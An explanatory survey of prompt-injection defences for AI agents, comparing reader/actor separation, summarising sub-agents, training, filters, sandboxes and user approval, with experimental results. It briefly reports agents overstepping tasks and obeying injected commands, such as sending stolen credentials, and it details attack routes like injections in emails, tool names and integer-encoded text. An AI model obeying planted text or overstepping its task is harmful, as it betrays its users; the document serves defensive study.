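The ordinary agent leaked the code in 63 of 100 attempts, and the separated agent leaked it in none. Utility was 90% for the ordinary agent and 91% for the separated one. Scheduling suits this approach because a time slot is already a choice from a short list, and the actor needs little else from the email. The other person can still find out when the user is free, which is unavoidable when arranging a meeting.

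Jacob and colleagues say that the dual LLM pattern could not handle any of the three applications. That claim seems too strong for the calendar application, where an ordinary function could compare hidden times with free ones, much as the comparison function did with hidden hotel prices. The claim is more convincing for the third application.

That application is an agent that fixes bugs reported by the public. Jacob and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that show whether a repair works. They removed the feature requests, which left 247 bugs, and ran Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They added an injection to each report, instructing the agent to create an unrelated file in the project.

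Here the reader gets the report and a read-only copy of the code. It finds the likely location of the bug and returns the file's number in a sorted list of the project's files, along with a list of line numbers. A short program checks these values and adds the developer's limits, such as the maximum size of the repair. The actor, which never sees the report, then opens the file, studies the code around those lines, writes a repair and runs the project's tests.

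| Application | Test cases | What the actor learns | Utility, ordinary → separated | Attack success, ordinary → separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 500 instructions | Two median scores, number of reviews | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar | 100 pairs | List of time slots | 90% → 91% | 63% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | 247 bugs | File number, line numbers | 49.7% → 14.6% | 94.3% → 0% |

The separated bug-fixing agent solved fewer than a third as many problems as the ordinary one. Its actor receives the bug's location but no description of what is wrong. If a report describes a function that returns the wrong date in leap years, the actor receives only an approximate location, such as "near line 210". Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to this missing context and leave ways of recovering it to future work. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the loss, because they measured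 the separated agent's utility with the injection still in the report.

Letting the reader return even a location is better than letting it return nothing. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which the reader could tell the actor nothing. That version solved none of 232 SWE-bench Lite bugs, whereas an ordinary agent with the same model, GPT-5.2, solved 61.2%.

### How much a number can carry

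The argument that numbers cannot contain a command holds for numbers as people normally use them, such as a rating of 84. But computers store all text as numbers, so a large enough number can encode a sentence. The safety of a typed value therefore depends on how many different values it can take, as well as on its type.

A field that can take *n* different values carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible values. A yes-or-no answer therefore carries at most one bit, and a score from 0 to 10, which has 11 possible values, carries at most about 3.5. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this limit to messages between an agent's parts. If code maps every message onto one of *n* approved values, with one more outcome for messages that match none of them, each message carries at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits. Later processing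 can't increase that amount, so the limit holds even if an attacker fully controls the model that wrote the message.

Here are the limits for several return values, with ordinary text for comparison:

| Return value | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice from a list of three | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Hotel schema above, for one hotel | 808,808 | 19.6 bits |
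| Integer of up to 20 digits | 10²⁰ | 66 bits |
| 50 line numbers in a file of 1,000 lines | 1,000⁵⁰ | 498 bits |
| 100 characters of English text | about 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 bits |

At the usual eight bits per character, a 20-digit integer can hold eight characters. An integer with no upper limit can hold text of any length, and so can a decimal with unlimited digits or a list of unlimited length. Fifty line numbers could hold 62 characters, even though each is an ordinary integer that passes its own check. Jacob and colleagues describe the line numbers in their bug-fixing agent simply as a list of integers. A developer who follows their design should also limit the length of such lists, so that an attacker can't spread a message across many entries.

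This arithmetic does not show that such an attack would work. The actor would have to recognise the digits as encoded text, decode them and obey the result, with nothing readable prompting it to do so. The case studies did not test this, because all three attacks were plain English instructions. Hu and colleagues let a fully compromised reader pass up to 100 readable characters to an actor running GPT-5.2, with a detector screening each message, and used another model to search for effective messages. The actor carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 runs (4.7%), and in none when they repeated those 11 cases five times each. If 100 readable characters succeed so rarely, eight encoded ones should be close to harmless against a recent model, though a list of several hundred integers might not be.

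Limits can often be tight without removing useful information. A hotel price, for example, does not need 20 digits. In the calendar study, the week has 63 one-hour slots between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. The attacker controls the order of the slots in a list and can repeat them, so a longer list can carry more information. If code sorts the list and removes duplicates, each slot is either in or out, so the list can carry at most 63 bits, and the actor still has what it needs to schedule the meeting.

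Costa and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning in FIDES, whose labels record a value's type as well as whether it is trusted. They rank types by how much information they can carry, with booleans below enums and enums below free text. Their looser policy uses this ranking to let the actor take a consequential action after reading an untrusted boolean, but not after reading an untrusted paragraph. In their example, a user asks the agent to check the latest emails and add any proposed meeting to the calendar. The reader first returns only whether there is a meeting request. If there is, a second call to the reader puts the date, time and participants into an opaque variable, which the actor passes to the calendar. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it, so those results don't show how well it works.

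### Many small answers

In *L3M*, a system from Amazon for running agents, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) restrict the reader's reply to one of three fixed words, which allows at most 1.6 bits per call. The total grows with every call, so a hundred calls could carry 158 bits. They also state that the limit holds only if timing and failures reveal nothing more. If a hostile page can make the reader crash or take a minute longer, and the actor can notice, the actor in effect receives a fourth answer that the schema does not list.

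*The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern* (Iskhakov, 2025) describes a commercial product designed around repeated questions and modelled on the board game *Guess Who?*. The actor can't see the untrusted content, so it asks the reader multiple-choice questions about it and gets back only the number of an option. It might ask whether a message contains a request, then what kind of request, and continue for several rounds until it knows enough to act. Names and other exact details stay out of the actor's context until the final response. If the answers don't provide enough information, the system asks the user to decide. Iskhakov says this is rare but gives no figures.

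This arrangement is more flexible than a schema that a developer writes once, because the actor can ask about things nobody anticipated. That flexibility also gives a false answer more influence. Suppose the actor asks whether Hotel C needs a document from the guest, whether the document is a passport, and whether the guest should send it by email. A reader under the attacker's control can answer yes each time. The answers contain no command, but they confirm one that the actor has put together itself, and an actor with access to the travel folder might email the passport scan. This attack depends on the actor asking such questions, which it can't do with the fixed hotel schema because there is no field for documents.

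The number of bits in the reader's answer limits how much an attacker can say, but the harm depends on what the actor does with each possible answer. If the answer is an enum with four options, a developer can check what the actor would do if each one were false. A paragraph of text has too many possible values to check this way.

### False values and missing facts

Jacob and colleagues' guarantee covers injected commands but not misleading information that has the correct form. In their example, an agent trades shares on the basis of social media posts. Even if the reader returns only a single integer for the mood of each post, an attacker could move the agent's trades by flooding the site with negative posts about a company. On the hotel errand, a false rating for Hotel C would likewise pass every check in the schema. Jacob and colleagues regard such deception as arguably distinct from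 prompt injection, but accept that it can do harm. The zeros in their table therefore apply only to the commands they injected, not to false information such as a made-up hotel rating.

They also admit that it can be hard to find a set of fields that keeps the agent useful. It seems easy in two of the three applications, because a time slot already comes from a short list and the hotel errand needs only a few numbers. It seems harder for bug reports, which explain what someone expected to happen and what happened instead. Few developers could write a list of choices that covers every such explanation.

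Hu, Jacob and Wagner, who worked on both papers, took up this problem in *Twin Agent*. Hu and colleagues object that typed interfaces are rigid and that developers have to design them by hand for each task. Outside content often mixes a few useful facts with a lot of irrelevant material, and which facts are useful may become clear only halfway through the task. *Twin Agent* keeps the limit on how much may cross the boundary but drops the restriction on types, so its reader can write the actor a short note in ordinary language.

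## The view that the reader may return a written summary

In the *Twin Agent* tests, the reader's notes could be at most 100 characters long, and a detector screened each one. In a looser design without these restrictions, a sub-agent that has no dangerous tools reads the page and writes back as much prose as the task needs, or fills in a form with fields for ordinary text.

Suppose the user wants to know which of the three hotels would suit their mother, who walks with a stick. A developer is unlikely to have written a schema with a field for the broken lift at Hotel B, or for the ground-floor room that Hotel A keeps for guests who phone ahead. A reader that writes prose can report both in two sentences. In most open-ended research, the person asking doesn't know beforehand which facts will matter. The design is also easy to build, because the developer adds one model call and a prompt asking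 for a summary, and has no interpreter or policies to maintain.

A reader without an email tool can't send the passport scan, whatever instructions the page contains. Its summary should also weaken the attack on the actor, because the attacker no longer chooses the words. Injections often rely on a tone of urgency or a false claim of authority, which a summary tends to lose. Querna's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes this at C1, a company whose software manages employees' access to computer systems, but gives no test results. An employee might write that a request is critical and that the system must approve it immediately. The reader should report that the employee considers the request urgent, and leave out the demand for approval. C1's readers usually return a fixed choice and write a summary only when a fixed choice isn't enough.

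How much the rewording helps depends on what the injection does to the reader. If the reader recognises the planted instruction, it can leave it out or report it as suspicious. A reader that is partly fooled might write that Hotel C requires guests to email a passport scan, which turns the command into a plausible fact. If the attacker controls the reader completely, the summary contains whatever the attacker wants. By the measure used for typed values, a 600-character paragraph can carry almost 4,000 bits, compared with about 20 for the hotel schema. Attacking this design is still harder than attacking a single agent, because one planted text has to steer the reader into writing a second text that steers the actor. But the design doesn't rule this out, so the actor's own resistance to injections still matters.

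### What current products do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads most web pages this way. According to Anthropic's reference for its tools, the main model gives the WebFetch tool an address and a question. The tool downloads the page and converts it to simple formatted text. For most fetches, a separate model call answers the question from that text, and the main model receives only the answer. Anthropic lists the use of a separate context window for web fetches among Claude Code's safeguards against malicious prompts.

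The tool reference calls WebFetch "lossy by design". If the answer doesn't mention parking, for example, the question may not have covered it. Anthropic suggests fetching the page again with a more specific question, or downloading the unprocessed page with `curl`, a command-line program. Using `curl` removes the separation, because the raw page enters the context of the model that holds the tools. The similarly named tool in Anthropic's programming interface, for developers who build their own agents, doesn't provide the separation either. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, it gives Claude the full page, with an option for Claude to filter the page with code first.

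Claude Code can also hand a whole side task to a sub-agent, which works in its own context window and returns a summary. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends this mainly for tasks that would flood the main conversation with search results or file contents. What the sub-agent can do depends on its type:

| Sub-agent | Tools it gets |
|---|---|
| Explore and Plan (built in) | Read-only tools |
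| General-purpose (built in) | Every tool available to sub-agents |
| Custom, with no tool list | The main conversation's tools, minus a short list |
| Custom, with a tool list | Only the listed tools that are available to sub-agents |

Sub-agents run in the background by default, which removes some more built-in tools. They can still run commands, edit files, fetch web pages and use every tool connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. If the user has connected an email account through MCP, a custom sub-agent that reads hotel pages can use that account too, unless someone has restricted its tools. Sub-agents also normally inherit the main conversation's permission mode, which determines when Claude Code asks the user for approval.

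A developer who wants a real reader has to define one. In Claude Code's format, it might look like this:

```
---
name: page-reader
description: Reads one web page and answers a question about it
tools: WebFetch
omitClaudeMd: true
---
Answer the question using only what the page says.
```

The `tools` line removes access to the travel folder and the email account. The next line keeps out the user's instruction files, which custom sub-agents otherwise load at the start and which may contain private details. This reader can still request web addresses, so it keeps some power to act. The tool list also needs careful choosing, since one of Anthropic's examples, a "research agent with restricted capabilities", can't use the editing tools but can still run shell commands.

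OpenClaw leaves the separation to its users as well. Its *Prompt injection* recommends that a read-only or tool-disabled agent summarise untrusted content and pass the summary to the main agent. OpenClaw gives each incoming Gmail message its own session, but the agent in that session keeps its usual tools and file permissions, so OpenClaw advises sending untrusted mail to a dedicated reader. It also tells users to limit which agents can message each other, because by default any agent can message any other.

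### The OpenClaw experiment

The main test of this design is *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (March 2026), by Cheng and Tsao of the security company Trend Micro. They took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send messages its user hadn't requested. The challenge used two older models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o mini, and collected 461,640 submissions. Cheng and Tsao kept the successful attacks from its first phase and removed duplicates, which left 22,899.

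They then ran each of these against a single OpenClaw agent using GPT-5 mini. Only 649 (2.83%) succeeded, and these became the test set for three defences.

With *two agents*, the reader sees the emails and has one tool, which stores a summary. The actor can fetch the summary, store a result and send email, but never sees the original messages. With *JSON formatting*, a single agent reads the emails and keeps the email tool, but puts its summary into a form with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items. The full defence uses two agents and makes the reader fill in the form.

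The challenge has four scenarios. In two of them, software searches the mailbox for relevant messages and adds them to the prompt (labeled "retrieval" in the table). The table's last three columns give the number of successful attacks.

| Scenario | Attacks | JSON only | Two agents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two emails; make the agent send a message | 149 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten emails; same goal | 211 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
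| Ten emails with retrieval; same goal | 116 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten emails with retrieval; leak a budget figure | 173 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **649** | **92 (14.18%)** | **2 (0.31%)** | **0 (0%)** |

When the form was the only defence, it did little to stop leaks of the budget figure, which succeeded 28.3% of the time. Cheng and Tsao point out that an injection can put instructions into the free-text fields, and that a single agent can still act on the original email.

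They also used a short program to search the full defence's summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases. The program could have blocked suspicious summaries, but they let all of them through to measure how often injected content got past the reader. The program flagged 63.7% of the summaries, or about 413 of the 649. This is a rough measure, because an email address in a summary may be harmless and a reworded command might match none of the patterns.

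Cheng and Tsao call the defence structural, meaning that it holds however a model behaves. This is true of the reader, which has no way to send email, but not of the actor, which could send email and often received injected content. The actor did nothing harmful in those cases, though the architecture did not prevent it from doing harm.

### How much the zero shows

Cheng and Tsao report a baseline attack success rate of 100% because they selected only attacks that had already succeeded once against the single agent. Models respond with some randomness, so an attack that works once may fail the next time. They don't report a second run without defences, so some of the attacks they credit the defences with stopping might have failed anyway.

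An extreme case shows how large this effect could be. If all 22,899 attacks had the same 2.83% chance of success, about 649 would succeed in the first run, and only about 18 of those would succeed in a second run, still with no defence. The real attacks surely vary in strength, so the true number should be higher. In the JSON test, 92 attacks succeeded again, and unless the form helped the attacker, at least about that many should succeed again without it.

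On that basis, separating the agents reduced the number of successful attacks from somewhere between 92 and 649 to 2. This is still a large effect, an improvement of at least about 46 times, compared with the 323 times that Cheng and Tsao report. The result for JSON formatting is much less certain, because attacks failing when repeated could alone explain most of the fall from 100% to 14.18%. The few successful attacks in the *Twin Agent* study also failed when repeated.

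Zero successes in 649 attempts also leaves room for a small risk. If each attempt independently succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁴⁹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.46%. The result is therefore compatible with any success rate up to roughly that level for attacks of this kind. Only about 413 summaries gave the actor any injected content to obey, and the same calculation for those gives a limit of about 0.7%. The form's contribution to the full defence is also uncertain. If the form made no difference and the two configurations produced two successes in total, both would occur in the configuration without the form a quarter of the time.

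These limits don't cover adaptive attacks, which Cheng and Tsao did not test. The challenge participants wrote their attacks for other models and for an assistant that read its emails directly, so they had no reason to write something that would survive a summary and then influence a second model. The field for action items would be an obvious target for an attacker who knew about the form.

The task was also unusually easy to protect. The user wanted emails summarised or a question about them answered, so the actor never needed its email tool, and every email it sent was a mistake. A real assistant might have to answer a customer or forward an invoice. It would then send email based on the summary, and an attacker might only have to change the recipient. Cheng and Tsao report no measure of utility, so the experiment doesn't show how well the pair of agents would do such work. They also don't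 report how many legitimate emails their program would have flagged, which a company would want to know before using it to block summaries.

### When the isolated agent inspects the text

If injected content can get into most summaries, a developer might have the isolated agent check for it before anything reaches the actor. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, built such a system for WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools to an agent. A shop could offer a checkout tool, for instance, so the agent doesn't have to find and click the right buttons. The page supplies each tool's name, description and output, and an attacker could hide an injection in any of them. The attacker need not own the site, because a compromised advertising script on the page can also offer tools.

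The system's browser layer records which site each tool was registered under and gives the tool a trust label. It can't distinguish the site's own scripts from an advertising script on the same page, because the browser treats both as part of the site. Two agents sit above this layer. The isolated agent can't call tools. It inspects tool descriptions and returned content for injections, and forwards what passes to the actor, which can call tools. Approved text can therefore reach the actor in its original form, so the isolated agent is more of an inspector than a summariser.

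Lee and colleagues compared four levels of defence, with 80 attempts for each combination of defence and hiding place. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and the attacker received the stolen data.

| Defence | Successes, attack in description | Successes, attack in returned content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Labels only | 71 | 38 |
| Removing text by a fixed rule | 25 | 2 |
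| Inspection by the isolated agent | 0 | 2 |

Labels alone made almost no difference, because a hostile script could register a tool and receive valid credentials for it as easily as a legitimate script could. The browser also assigned the label before the tool had returned anything. Inspection stopped every attack in a tool description. For returned content, replacing the text with a placeholder, without a model reading it, worked as well as inspection. However, inspection can still let harmless content reach the actor.

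With inspection, the actor completed 56 of 80 tasks while under attack, compared with 61 of 80 with no attack and no defence. That difference could be due to chance. The security result is also fairly uncertain with so few attempts, since zero successful attacks in 80 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.7%.

Lee and colleagues then tested an adaptive attacker who knew the isolated agent's instructions and could see which attacks succeeded. The attacker got 15 of 16 attacks past the check on descriptions, usually after rewriting them once. These attacks worked because the attacker had moved the influence into the tool's name and the actor called the tool before the inspection was complete, not because the isolated agent misjudged the text. Lee and colleagues propose delaying all calls until the isolated agent has checked everything the actor can see, including names. This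 should also stop the two attacks that still worked through returned content, which they attribute to early calls.

The contrast between no successes in 80 and 15 in 16 is a reason for caution about the OpenClaw result, which has no adaptive test. It also shows that an inspector can catch attacks only in the text it inspects. In Cheng and Tsao's design, the actor saw only the stored summary of the email, so an attacker would have had to get through the reader.

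### Trusting a summary because the system wrote it

Software can mark outside text before a model reads it. For example, OpenClaw puts boundary markers around some external content and adds a note saying it is external. A summary is new text written by the developer's own sub-agent, so it may arrive without such marks.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) warns about this, which it calls trust escalation. Anthropic sees value in sub-agents that isolate untrusted content and return structured facts. But if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's output more than a raw tool result because it came from "us", attackers gain a new route for injections. On the hotel errand, an actor might ignore a request for a passport scan on Hotel C's page but accept it when its own sub-agent reports it as a check-in requirement. The sub-agent's rewording may also remove the odd phrasing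 or formatting that would have made the actor suspicious.

The natural reply is that a summary should keep the label of its source, as computed values already do in FIDES and CaMeL. A summary of Hotel C's page would then carry the label of Hotel C's site, whichever model wrote it. Lee and colleagues apply a related idea to text that stays in an agent's memory. In one of their tests, a tool on one page returned instructions to make a bank transfer, and the agent moved to another page. Attacks succeeded 80% of the time with no defence and 70% of the time when the system removed only the tool. None succeeded when the system also stopped trusting the text the tool had left behind and used the rest of its defences.

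If the summary of the hotel pages keeps its untrusted label, an actor under the main policy in FIDES can't book a room after reading it. A developer who enforces the label strictly therefore ends up close to the view that the acting model should never read outside text.

A system could relax the rule by asking the user before any action that depends on a labelled summary, but users may approve these requests without checking them carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

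In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model called a classifier approves or blocks many actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier also reviews a sub-agent's actions before its results go back to the main agent, in case an injection took over the sub-agent during the task. According to the current documentation, the classifier reviews the final report too. If it finds something suspicious, the system still delivers the results but puts a security warning before them, so the main agent has to decide how much of the report to rely on.

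## The view that one agent can read and act if the model is trained and its surroundings are restricted

Every boundary described so far keeps part of the page from the actor, and agents do much worse on some tasks as a result. The bug-fixing agent whose actor learned only a location solved fewer than a third as many problems as the one that read the report. Some developers therefore keep a single agent that both reads and acts, as OpenAI does in its Atlas browser. They train the model to ignore injections and restrict what it can reach in case it obeys one anyway.

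Much of an agent's value comes from reacting to what it finds. Hotel A might post a notice on its page that online booking is down this week and that it takes reservations by email. An agent that reads this can write to the hotel, but an actor that receives only the fields of the hotel schema can't. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C discusses a simple rule for avoiding injections, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. An agent reading Hotel C's page could then do only what the user would let Hotel C do, which doesn't include using the card. According to The Record, a security news site, the rule's author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."

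Separating the reader from the actor also guards only against outside attackers. Anthropic lists two other sources of trouble, users who ask for something harmful and models that overstep while trying to finish a task. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt to steal login credentials. Claude sent the credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a system using the dual LLM pattern would also have treated it as trusted. Blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped the theft, whoever wrote the instruction.

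### Training and filters

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trains the agent in Atlas. A second model is trained by reinforcement learning to find injections that work. It can first test an injection in a simulator, which returns the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that succeeded and repeats the cycle. In one attack found this way, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the CEO when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

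Training on more attacks doesn't always protect a model better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes how researchers retrained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on attacks found by two different tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then tried new attacks on 40 tasks they knew to be vulnerable. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other model in 11. The larger collection gave weaker protection in three of the four setups, probably because it contained many rewordings of a few tricks.

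Their own method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept revising their injections for around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks.

Filters add a second chance to catch an attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes probes that inspect the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In some products a classifier also blocks dangerous actions, so an attack there has to get past both. In Claude Code's auto mode, this classifier stops about 83% of the cases in which Claude oversteps while trying to be helpful, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Those figures are weak evidence of how well it stops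 injections, because an attacker can try to make a harmful action look like part of the task.

A filter on incoming text can also prevent an agent from doing much of its useful work. PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags, removed information its agent needed. Help Net Security reports that under one attack, the agent finished only 16.19% of its tasks.

### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

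A *sandbox* is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can reach. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has chosen. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, so code running inside it can't leak them, even if an injection has fooled the model.

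If the agent needs some network access, a list of approved addresses can limit where data goes, although data may still leave through an approved address. The restrictions can also have gaps. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a downloaded project run code before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted it. Anthropic found that widely used components, such as the software that runs its virtual machines, held up well, and that the failures were in parts it had written itself.

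Sandboxes suit programming better than booking hotels. A coding agent can do much of its work offline in one folder, so a tight sandbox barely limits it. The hotel agent has to visit strangers' websites, pay by card and send email. A sandbox can block connections to unknown addresses, and it can keep the travel folder out of the agent's reach if the booking doesn't require a passport. But it can't distinguish a booking at Hotel A from one at Hotel C, because both use the same permitted tool. For tasks like this, more depends on the model and on the user's approval.

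### Approval by the user

Atlas asks the user to confirm certain actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Claude Code originally asked before every file change, command or network connection. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of the requests. Most were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But *approval fatigue*, security engineers' term for the decline in attention that comes with frequent requests, appeared within weeks of the launch.

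The sandbox reduced the number of permission prompts by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't do much damage. Experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often when it went wrong. Anthropic doubts that this oversight will last, since agents are writing longer commands and running in groups, which makes mistakes harder to notice.

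### How often attacks succeed now

Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, runs the prompt injection tests that AI developers cite most often. On one of its benchmarks, attackers got past Claude Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time with a single attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In May 2026, Anthropic reported corresponding rates of about 0.1% and 5–6% for Claude Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, where the repeated attempts were adaptive.

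Claude models soon did so well on that benchmark that their scores barely differed, so Anthropic replaced it with a harder one based on public competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that in one of these competitions, 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and at least some attacks succeeded against every model. The new benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that worked across several models, in tasks such as coding and operating a computer.

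| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect Prompt Injection | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |

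The last three rows come from the Opus 5 system card of July 2026. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and rival models through their public services, which may have safeguards, so the comparison shouldn't favor Claude. But the attacks predate Opus 5's release, so the result shows how well Opus 5 resists attacks that worked on other models. An attacker who studied Opus 5 itself might do better.

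Gray Swan began publishing its own comparison in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attacks succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Opus 5's July score of 2.0% would have beaten both Gemini models, so the two sets of results probably aren't comparable. Models that anyone can download and run did worst. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer who builds on one of these models can't rely on its training to stop attacks. Gray Swan (2026) also does private evaluations for AI companies, but says it pays for the public ones itself and keeps full control over the findings.

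OpenAI's newest figure is for GPT-6 Sol. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI measured 97.13% robustness in October, which would mean that about 2.9% of indirect injections succeeded. This figure may not be comparable with Gray Swan's numbers either. VentureBeat points out that for GPT-5.5, OpenAI had tested only attacks it already knew, on a single type of tool.

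Attack success rates also vary a lot with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers got through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Browsing has improved the most. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successes in 129 test scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested on that basis that the problem might be over. But if the scenarios were a fair sample, the result would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

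### What one in a thousand means

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the next. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This gives a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and about 63% in 1,000. Trying again takes little effort for an attacker who can generate new pages automatically, so a valuable target may not stay safe for long even if the success rate per attempt seems negligible.

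However, the benchmark results don't fit the assumption that attempts are independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attacks would have succeeded 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula predicts 38% within 15 attempts, compared with a measured 20%.

The likely reason is that weaknesses are concentrated in a few tasks. If attacks work 10% of the time on one task in a hundred and never on the other 99, the average is still 0.1%. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen task has only about a 1% chance of succeeding, because the task is probably safe. But an attacker who knows which task is weak will almost certainly succeed within 50 attempts. The formula may therefore overstate the danger to a typical task and understate it for a weak one, and real attackers can learn from their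 failures which tasks are weak.

Many users also run the same model, so an injection that works on one agent will probably work on others. The expected number of victims is the same whether or not the agents fail independently. If a million agents read a planted instruction and 0.1% obey it, about 1,000 users will have a hijacked agent.

### The Attacker Moves Second

Low attack success rates in published tests have misled people before. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They argued that the original tests had used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones, whereas a real attacker will study the defence and adapt to it. They therefore adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants.

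Ten of the defences deal at least partly with prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to produce forbidden material.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
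| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters that detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The change for MetaSecAlign was typical. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time on the same benchmark. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

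These numbers don't carry over directly to the newest models. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in the setting its developers had used, often with smaller or older models, and they warn against comparing the percentages with one another. They also didn't limit the attacker to a realistic budget. They make an exception for training in which the attacks improve along with the model, the only kind that has given meaningful robustness in related fields. OpenAI trains Atlas roughly this way. The 5–6% that Anthropic reports for 100 adaptive attempts is far below the rates in the table, although an attacker with more than 100 attempts would presumably do better.

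The 12 defences did not include separating the reader from the actor, even though five of the paper's authors had also worked on CaMeL. The study is strong evidence against relying on a prompt, a filter or training on a fixed set of attacks, but it doesn't show that separation survives an adaptive attacker. Looser forms of separation, where a model still has to judge text, are probably vulnerable to such an attacker too. With a strict boundary, an attacker who fully controls the reader still can't add an action to the plan, though adapting the attack to the reader could help produce a false answer that is more useful to the attacker.

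### Whether the problem will go away

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company expects to keep finding attacks before criminals do, which should make attacks rarer and more expensive. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites when it doesn't need an account, and to give it specific tasks. An instruction like "Review my emails and take whatever action is needed" gives an attacker more opportunity to misdirect the agent than a request to find one invoice.

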